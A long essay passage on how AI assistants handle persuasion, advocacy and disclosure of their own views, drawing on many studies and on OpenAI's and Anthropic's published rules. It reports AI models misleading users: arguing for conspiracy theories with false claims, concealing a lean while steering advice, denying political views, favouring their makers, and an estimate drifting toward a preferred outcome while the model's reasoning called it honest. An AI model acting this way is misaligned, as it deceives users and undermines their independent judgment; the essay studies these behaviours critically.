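Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this does little to reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinion moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and 6.3 among those who also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. The label alone gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI.

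The instructions that participants saw included an order to hide the persuasive goal, which may have caused some of the distrust. An advocate that was open from the start might lose less influence. But even a general warning can reduce an advocate's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that people can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The warnings cut attitude change by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

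Warnings about bias can also make people less open to good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, on issues such as rent control, with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with that consensus. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants abandoned their original view, compared with 22.1% of those who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning reduced average persuasion by 28%. People who had read it wrote more and argued back more, but they were resisting claims that most economists accept. Developers should therefore tell users about an assistant's real aims and known leanings, and avoid vague warnings about bias that discredit everything it says.

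### When one side is false

Studies of conspiracy theories show what advocacy does when the evidence for the two sides is very unequal. Potter and colleagues note earlier work finding that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in such theories for more than two months. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also increase belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

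Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued against it, and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants thought the model gave them more new information and stronger arguments when it was misleading them, and they didn't rate it as more biased. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards had similar effects.

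Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments changed this. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour, so it moved people more than twice as far toward the truth as away from it. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% in the previous experiment to 5.9%. The instruction did not remove the danger, because a model can mislead people by selecting which true statements to present.

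The result is encouraging for disputes about facts, but such an instruction can do much less in disputes about values. There are accurate arguments both for and against accepting some risk of catastrophe in return for earlier cures, so the side the assistant argued for would decide which way users moved.

### The case for an open advocate

One reason to let an assistant argue for one side is that some positions have better support than others. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who believed an economic misconception could raise objections and get answers, and about a third of them changed their minds. A balanced summary might have persuaded fewer of them. But an assistant can also answer objections while giving each position due weight. The case for advocacy is strongest where the evidence heavily favors one side, which it doesn't on most questions about the pace of AI.

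Another reason to advocate is that silence favours the stronger side, as Fisher and colleagues argued. But this is only a reason to tell users about the alternatives, which the assistant can do without recommending one.

People may also learn more from a committed opponent than from a summary of the opponent's views. A supporter of full speed who tries to answer a determined advocate of a halt will find out which of their own arguments are weak. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed them than after talking to either of two other kinds of chatbot. The paper suggests that such conversations could prepare people for open-minded discussion. But not everyone may benefit. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which draws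 on the conversations of 336 people, suggests that people with moderate views were easier to convince, while those with extreme views could become more entrenched.

Adults can choose to hear a one-sided case, as they do when they read a manifesto. This is a good argument for letting an assistant advocate when someone asks it to, but not when someone asks it an open question.

### The case against

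An assistant can make the same argument to millions of people, but its effect depends on how many of them discuss the subject with it. Suppose that a million people use an assistant and 1% of them talk to it at length about basic income. If the assistant changed votes as much as Velez and colleagues' open conversation did, it would shift about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the total. That could decide a close referendum but would not change public opinion much. The number would grow if people discussed politics with assistants more often.

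Critics also fear that people's views will become more alike. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. If most people used models with the same leanings, their views would move in the same direction. However, Hewitt and colleagues compared conversations with models to deliberative polls and found that views did not narrow after people talked to models that had not been instructed to persuade them. The fear is reasonable, but there is little evidence that views are already converging.

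A more immediate worry is the maker's power over what an assistant argues. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. They chose basic income for their own experiment partly because AI companies have an interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies guaranteed income as a response to jobs lost to AI. Developers have an even more direct interest in the pace of AI, since the rules in dispute would apply to their own products.

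Developers outside the largest companies can also build persuasive AI. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one most likely to change the user's mind. This made a small, freely available Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a rule that stopped only the leading assistants from advocating would leave other persuasive systems in use.

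Users also can't easily check what an advocate tells them. Someone who hears 22 factual claims in a short conversation won't look most of them up, and participants in the study by Costello and colleagues did not notice that the model arguing for a falsehood was more biased. This is the most serious objection to advocacy by an assistant that people use to help them think, because it applies even if the developer is honest and the user knows the assistant has taken a side.

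### Arguing only on request

An assistant could describe the positions by default and argue for one only when a user asks. This would keep most advocacy out of its conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in late September 2026, when about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%.

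A user who asks for a one-sided case knows that the assistant is trying to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, giving people this information halved the persuasive effect. Because half the effect remained, the developer still has to care about what the assistant says. The developer could require accurate arguments, limit the assistant to a few claims with sources, and have it offer the opposing case afterwards. These suggestions are inferences from separate experiments, none of which tested the whole design.

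### Two advocates

Another option is to have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of the user. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

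A debate between two advocates raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one advocate, the share fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 (lower is better). With one advocate, the score was 0.335, which is worse than answering "50%" every time.

The average for single advocates combines two very different results, though. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that participants ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the lone advocate argued for the truth, and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. With two opposing advocates, they ended up right in 70%. A lone advocate would therefore have to be right about 70% of the time to do as well as a debate. The exact threshold would differ for other subjects and models, but the same reasoning applies. On a well-studied question such as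 whether vaccines cause autism, a good assistant is right far more often than that, and a debate would only help the false side. Nobody has shown that an assistant is that reliable on whether China would keep to a treaty, so two advocates are the safer choice there.

A debate about values can't be scored against a correct answer, but it can still show users the best reply to an argument they like. The two sides need comparable skill and accuracy, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest this doesn't happen automatically. Users should also know that the advocates are playing a part. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters had instructions never to concede. An assistant using this method should therefore drop both roles at the end and say which factual claims held up.

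### A market of partisan assistants

Companies could also offer openly partisan assistants, much as newspapers have political leanings, and let people choose. No single company would then control the argument, and each side could expose the other's errors. But this only works if people hear more than one side, and they would probably choose an assistant that agrees with them. In Stray and colleagues' study of balanced answers, people found an answer that took their side about as fair as a balanced one. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who thought ChatGPT was biased against their party were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

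If people sort themselves in this way, partisan assistants would change few minds, since they would mostly talk to people who already agree. They could still greatly affect what people do. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A market of partisan assistants might therefore produce more petitions, donations and perhaps votes on every side, without any side understanding the others better.

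One side's assistant might also be more persuasive than the other's. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. According to Velez and colleagues, it found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to persuade better than the others. A side whose assistant ran on a more persuasive model would have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its case.

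## When does withholding a view mislead?

People at least know which side an open advocate is on, but if they ask an assistant for its view and get none, they have to guess why. They may conclude that the arguments are evenly matched or that the assistant's answers favour nobody, and the assistant can give either impression without saying anything false.

### What an answer implies

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people communicate more than they say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means staying relevant, giving as much information as the conversation needs and saying only what they have grounds to believe. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys by relying on this assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party. Barb answers that she has to work, and Alan gathers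 that she isn't going. If Barb does have to work but knows she is going to the party as well, she has misled Alan without lying.

Leaving something out can have the same effect. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill's 1867 explanation of this. Somebody who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker didn't see all of them, because a speaker who had would probably have said so. Mill added that the inference only works if the speaker knew whether those were all the children.

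Suppose a user asks which of three camps has the best evidence for its AI forecasts, and the assistant answers, "Thoughtful people hold all three views." That is true, but the user will infer that the assistant found the evidence equally strong for each. If the user had only asked what the camps believe, the same answer would imply nothing about the evidence. Grice noted that a speaker can openly opt out of giving the information requested. An assistant that answers "I'd rather not rank them" leaves the user less informed but doesn't suggest that the evidence is equal.

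Flatly denying that it has a view is riskier for an AI than withholding one. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked directly, says it holds no particular political views. The paper also lists several studies that found its answers leaning left, and Stray and colleagues found that GPT's default answers won more approval from liberals. Most users who ask want to know whether the answers favour a side, and they will take the denial to mean that they don't. On this evidence that is wrong, even if a developer could defend the denial by saying that a program has no beliefs.

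### Advice that leans without saying so

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their own positions out of the advice they give. They asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first forced each model to pick a side and treated its choice as its position. Then, in fresh conversations, a user leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored how strongly each reply backed either side, from −4 to +4.

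Suppose a model picks a halt when forced to choose, and its advice scores +3 towards a halt when the user favours one and +1 when the user opposes one. The average of the two scores, 2, measures how much the model's own position shapes its advice. Half the difference between them, 1, measures how much the user's view shapes it.

The model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. A model that was just testing the user's reasoning would criticise both groups of users about equally. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never presented a view as its own.

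| Model | Replies that criticised the user's position | Share of those that stated a view as the model's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

The last column is only a rough guide to honesty. When the researchers simply told models to argue for an assigned side, the same classifiers labeled 99% of replies as stating the model's own view, whichever side was assigned. The label therefore seems to pick up first-person phrasing, whether or not it matches the position the model chose.

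Two models can also withhold a verdict for different reasons. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer both avoided a verdict in about 88% of replies. But when forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals a strong position while Sonnet withholds a weak one. That is fair, and Muse's silence would mislead someone who asked whether it had a lean. But its position hardly influenced its policy advice, so it did little to steer people who didn't ask.

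An AI may also withhold its view from some users but not others. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed randomly assigned political identities before asking a question. On abortion, Google's Gemma never took a position, while Claude Opus 4.8 took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Users who aren't given a position can't know that others were, so they may assume the AI withholds its view from everyone.

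### Does a model have a view to withhold?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models represent the world internally and whether they have dispositions to act. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions needed to mean anything by their words, in which case "I favour pacing" would not express a view. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes a position in between. He uses "quasi-beliefs" to explain some of what beliefs would explain about a model's behaviour, without claiming that they are real beliefs.

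Experiments can at least show whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgments and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney disease screening. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for each case, meant to represent the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions generally ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time. This is good evidence that such models behave as if they had beliefs about facts, but the experiment did not cover values.

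Answers about values and the nature of the world seem easier to shift. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models on 119 positions about topics such as human nature and justice. Each model answered fairly consistently when asked again. But a 171-word instruction based on ideas such as mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of the positions, and even "You are a tax accountant" shifted some. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) found that the values five small models expressed in short answers correlated only weakly with those they expressed in long ones. A model's forced choice may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will lean in an essay.

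A developer can report these tendencies without settling the philosophical questions. For example, an assistant could tell the user (with invented figures here), "When testers made this model choose between pacing and a halt, it chose pacing 80 times out of 100, but less often when they gave it a different role." That is more informative than "I believe in pacing" and more honest than "I have no views".

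The report should come from tests, because a model's account of itself can be wrong. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one run, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down in steps to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Asking the model whether it was biased would not have helped the user much.

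### What teachers do

Education researchers have argued for decades about whether teachers should tell students their own views. In *Discussing Controversial Issues*, Kelly (1986) distinguished four roles for teachers, and an assistant could take a similar version of each.

| Role | Teacher | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps controversial issues out of the classroom | Declines the subject |
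| Exclusive partiality | Leads students to one position as the correct one | Argues for a side |
| Neutral impartiality | Runs a fair discussion and keeps their own view private | Presents the positions fairly and gives no verdict |
| Committed impartiality | Runs a fair discussion and shares their own view | Presents the positions fairly and gives an assessment |

Kelly thought committed impartiality was the most defensible approach. The Canadian education organisation EdCan Network explains that it isn't a contradiction, because neutrality is a stance a teacher takes, while impartiality is a way of running a discussion. A teacher who never reveals an opinion can still steer the class by choosing what to emphasise, and one who does reveal an opinion can still give every side a fair hearing. The models that criticised users' positions without mentioning their own appeared neutral but were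 not impartial.

Most of the twelve secondary school teachers interviewed for *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* preferred to keep their views private, partly because nobody could guarantee a tolerant classroom. This worry applies less to an AI assistant, because users usually talk to it without classmates present.

For their book *The Political Classroom*, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied whether high school teachers should share their political views. In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy (2017) distinguishes advocating a view from sharing it, which means presenting it as one among many. Of the 518 students in their study, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions, but those in favour felt strongly that teachers shouldn't push those opinions. About half of 35 teachers worried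 that sharing would influence students, while the students believed it had no effect on them, according to the Crooked Timber post *The Political Classroom*. Neither belief establishes whether sharing influences students, and people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

McAvoy also describes "political seepage", in which a teacher lets an opinion slip out as though it were a fact. In one of her examples, an economics teacher remarks that every indicator improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. The students get no data to check and no sign that the point is open to dispute. Seepage is worse than either sharing or withholding a view, and teachers typically don't remember doing it. Students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher had shared a view.

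The philosopher Michael Hand asks which questions a teacher should treat as settled. His "epistemic criterion", which builds on work by Robert Dearden, is that a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. If they can't, the teacher should endorse the correct answer, even if many people reject it. Hand applies this to moral questions as well as factual ones, so a question of value isn't automatically open.

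In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) defends the criterion for what he calls "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith object that the criterion leaves too little room between endorsing a view and staying neutral. They propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher offers a view with reasons and leaves the discussion open. This approach seems right for an assistant. The question of whether climate change is happening is settled, so an assistant that withheld the answer would be practising false balance. How fast AI will advance is an open question, so an assistant shouldn't present one answer as the truth, but it can still say which forecasts it finds better supported.

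### What doctors and genetic counsellors do

McAvoy remarks that a doctor usually works with one client at a time, while a high school teacher faces 20 to 40 students with competing needs. An assistant is closer to the doctor in this respect, and people expect doctors to recommend things. But not every patient or family wants a recommendation. Douglas White and colleagues (2009) showed videos of a doctor discussing life support to 169 people making decisions for patients in intensive care. Just over half preferred the version with a recommendation, and about two in five preferred the one without. It therefore makes sense to ask people whether they want a recommendation before giving one.

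A doctor's recommendation can also override a patient's judgment. In a 2002 experiment with imaginary medical choices, Andrea Gurmankin and colleagues found that one could draw people away from the treatment that was best for their health.

A British court case shows how withholding information can do harm. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her doctor didn't mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, partly because the doctor thought that women who heard about it would choose a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. By this standard, the doctor's belief that the risk would change women's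 choices was a reason to disclose it.

Genetic counsellors have traditionally been much more reticent. They help people decide, for example, whether to take a test for an inherited disease or continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis. Partly in reaction to the eugenics movement, the profession adopted a "non-directive" ideal, under which the counsellor supplies the facts and helps clients apply their own values. But the ideal is hard to follow. When Susan Michie and colleagues analysed 131 British consultations in 1997, they found that the average consultation included several pieces of advice.

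Doctors and patients usually share a goal, so a doctor's recommendation is mostly about how to reach it. Couples who see a genetic counsellor may want different things even when they have the same test result, so a counsellor who recommended an abortion would be choosing for them. Deciding how fast to develop AI involves choices about both goals and how to reach them. An assistant can therefore give its view when the user asks what a waiting period would achieve, and leave the decision to the user when they ask how much risk is worth taking.

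### Five questions and three requests

These comparisons suggest checking five things before withholding a judgment: whether the user asked for one (Grice's account), what the evidence supports (Hand's criterion), whether the point is one of fact or value (the contrast between doctors and counsellors), whether the information would change the decision (the Montgomery ruling), and whether the user can check the reasoning (the economics teacher's remark).

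| | "What are the main positions on how fast to develop AI?" | "Would the proposed waiting period gain much time?" | "Should I sign this petition for a halt?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the user ask for a judgment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the point factual or one of value? | The user wants a description | Factual | Both |
| How strong is the evidence? | Strong on what each camp says | Weak, mostly one group's model | Weak on whether a treaty would hold |
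| Would the user decide differently? | Probably not yet | Possibly | Yes |
| Can the user check the reasoning? | Yes, the positions are public | Partly, if the assistant names the model and its assumptions | Only if the assistant separates facts from values |

When a user asks for the main positions on a question, the assistant can describe them without saying which one it favors. This misleads nobody, because the user gets what they asked for.

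Answering "experts disagree" about the waiting period would mislead the user. A better answer is "Probably not much. One group's model estimates a delay of about two months to fully automated AI research, but that estimate is very uncertain." Weak evidence is a reason to state the judgment and how uncertain it is, since the user would otherwise have to guess how weak the evidence is.

The petition is a harder case. The assistant could say, "There is little evidence so far that rival countries could enforce a halt on each other, so I doubt one would last. But signing could still make sense if you think almost no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or want to show governments that people would support a treaty." This gives a judgment on the facts and leaves the value judgment to the user. If the user then asks what the assistant would do, it can openly decline to answer or report the tendency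 measured in tests, labelled as such. It shouldn't claim to have no lean if tests have found one.

### When the maker has a stake

Conflicts of interest need a separate rule because they matter even when the user hasn't asked for a judgment. Every AI assistant's maker has a financial stake in the future of AI, and several studies have looked for signs of that stake in the assistants' answers.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. A partiality score of 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable about their own maker and entirely unfavourable about the others. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. There was no significant effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. These scores are small, but no user could spot such a bias in a single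 conversation. Among the four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest models were the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models more often recognise a test.

The experiment doesn't show why this happens. Companies may have trained for it deliberately, or the models may have learned it from text that employees wrote. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model's idea of its identity contributes. Models preferred the company they were told had made them, even when that was false, and one test produced a preference for a company that didn't exist.

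Betley and colleagues tested forecasts, which are closer to the dispute over the pace of AI. A user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was a rival. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. A model might reasonably have taken this as a question about the particular company, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when the user asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models and Anthropic's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

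Models may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. This doesn't prove bias, since AI may be a good field to enter, but a second experiment provides stronger evidence. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, although real salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher than for matched jobs. Someone using an assistant to think about the future of work could become too optimistic about AI careers.

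None of these experiments tested whether models favour their makers' policy positions, for example whether Claude rates Anthropic's proposals on pacing more favourably than a halt. It isn't obvious which policy would benefit a maker most. A leading company might profit from full speed, or from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The assistant should therefore disclose its maker's stake without claiming to know which policy that stake favours. If a user asks Claude about the safety bill, it could say, "Anthropic built me and drafted this bill. The bill would apply to Anthropic too, but critics say it would burden smaller companies more." The developer should also publish the direction and size of any lean that tests have found on the subject.

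Mentioning the conflict of interest isn't enough. In the investment test, Claude often did so but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, human advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. An assistant should therefore also base its main claims on sources with no stake in the answer, where they exist. A vague warning that it may be biased would be worse, since such warnings also make people resist well-supported claims.

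### The case for keeping quiet

A teacher who shares a view has usually thought about it and can defend it all year. A model's leaning may be a by-product of training that nobody chose, and it can change with the next release. If the model shares that leaning with millions of users, they could treat it as expert advice. If people follow doctors' recommendations against their own interests, they may follow an assistant's too. Companies and governments would also have a reason to fight over an assistant's verdicts on values if it gave them.

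Withholding a view can also help the user think. McAvoy describes a teacher whose class is split over a ban on assault rifles. When a student asks what he thinks, he tells the class to decide for themselves and has someone from each side give the best argument for the view they reject. If he had answered, the students might have started debating him instead of each other.

These are good reasons for an assistant not to volunteer judgments about values, and even to decline to give them when asked, but they don't justify withholding judgments about facts. They also depend on an assistant having less influence when it keeps its position to itself, which is true only if the position stays out of its advice. In the experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, it often didn't. If an assistant criticises a user's position mainly when it would choose the other side, keeping quiet about its choice hides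 its influence without reducing it.

A developer that wants a reticent assistant therefore has to test the assistant's advice with users on both sides and make sure it declines the same questions for everyone. If the advice still favors one side, the developer should try to correct that and disclose any bias that remains.

It may be possible to stop a model's own position from affecting its advice. Pradhan and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of three open models that differed according to whether the model agreed with the user. They then pushed the activity against the model's own side while it wrote. On their scale, Qwen's advice went from 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it, and Ministral's also reversed, but Muse's barely moved on moral questions. A push that reverses a lean is too strong, and at full strength it also garbled about half of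 Ministral's replies. A push half as strong had a smaller effect and left 96% of Ministral's replies intact, so a developer might be able to find a setting at which the model's position hardly affects its advice.

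## How can the chosen conduct be written down and trained?

Pushing against a model's position can reduce its lean, but the developer first has to decide how the model should answer. Developers record such decisions in a behaviour specification, a written statement of how their models should behave, and then turn it into training material. The model learns from that material, not from the developers' intentions, so it can pick up bad habits even when the rule is good.

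### The rules OpenAI has written

OpenAI has published its rules in the Model Spec since 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a version that grouped its neutrality rules under the heading "Seek the truth together". The current version came out on 29 October 2026 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version rests on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

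In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text and the old "philosophically and practically similar". The October 2025 wording is therefore still a useful guide to OpenAI's approach, although the company has since changed some defaults.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model must never steer users to further its own agenda. Steering includes emphasizing points selectively, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Within this rule, the right answer depends on the request.

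| Request | What the model should do by default |
| --- | --- |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | Emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support |
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance |
| "Should slavery be legal?" | State clearly that slavery is wrong |
| "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" | Say yes, without inventing a controversy |
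| "Write an argument that cities should restrict buildings to at most three stories high" | Write the one-sided argument |
| "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." | Argue for taxes |

The question of how fast companies should develop AI doesn't fit any one row because it combines forecasts with values. The model has to separate the two, as it would in a good answer about signing a petition.

For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give positions attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, for example if most people believed that a treaty with China was impossible but most specialists thought it was feasible. A model should follow the evidence when the question is a forecast, but the quoted wording leaves the choice open.

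OpenAI's guidance on opinions is weaker. A model asked whether it believes in affirmative action may say that it has no opinions and offer to present several perspectives. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, the model in the sample answer flips an imaginary coin. This is harmless if the model doesn't lean either way, but Pradhan and colleagues found that some models take strong positions when forced to choose. For such a model, the coin flip would be a pretence. It would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rule against deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding.

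The rules are better on criticism of OpenAI itself, although this helps only users who think to ask for it. A user who asks for a critique of OpenAI for keeping its models closed should get one, and the company lists a refusal as a violation.

### Why only an explicit instruction overrides objectivity

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its "root" rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm. The company's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. The weakest rules are "guidelines", which a model may drop without being explicitly told to. For example, if a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate, it can drop the guideline against swearing.

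Objectivity is a user-level default, which a user can override only by explicitly asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity are "anchors for trust and predictability" and shouldn't drift with the mood of a conversation. Suppose a user has spent months arguing to ChatGPT for a halt to AI development. If objectivity were only a guideline, the model could infer that this user wants the case for a halt and give it in reply to an open question. The user might then mistake the answer for a fair summary.

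The 2026 version keeps this protection. According to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), users and developers can explicitly request a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing at their preferences. Newsroom America reports that the new version also has a section on how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. The two rules are in tension, because tailoring an answer to a user's interests can also tilt it towards their party. This may explain the very small lean found in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory, and a rule that distinguishes stance from relevance can't easily prevent it.

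In another passage of the new version, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because it would be substituting its own judgment for people's. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision.

A developer's override is harder to justify. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks what it believes. The developer knows that the instruction changed the answer, but OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

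OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. System messages, also called system prompts, are instructions that the company adds to a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They can slant a model quickly because they need no retraining. After Grok's "white genocide" episode in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt and started publishing its system prompts.

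OpenAI's promise is useful but narrow. It covers what the company intends, so it doesn't rule out an accidental slant, and it doesn't bind other companies that build on OpenAI's models. Outsiders also can't check it without seeing the messages.

### Rules or character

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's "principles and rules of action", and thinks the gap has widened. The January 2026 version compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant serving people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the best case for views it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance.

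The two companies ask for similar conduct but differ on what a model may say about itself. Claude may decline to share its view when asked directly, while acknowledging that it has one. If tests have found that a model leans one way, this is less misleading than saying "I don't have any opinions", but it assumes that a model has views, which philosophers dispute.

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing detailed rules. Greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and a public rule lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute. The argument for public rules is strong on contested futures, where users need to know whether an answer favours pacing by accident or by design.

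But rules need hard examples to be useful. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. An example about the flat Earth won't help a model decide how much weight to give one group's forecast of a two-month delay.

### What governments require

The US government has its own neutrality rules for the models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two requirements. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers may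 not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily discover them.

The truth-seeking requirement fits contested futures well. A model would satisfy it by reporting the two-month estimate and its uncertainty, but arguably not if it withheld the estimate to seem balanced.

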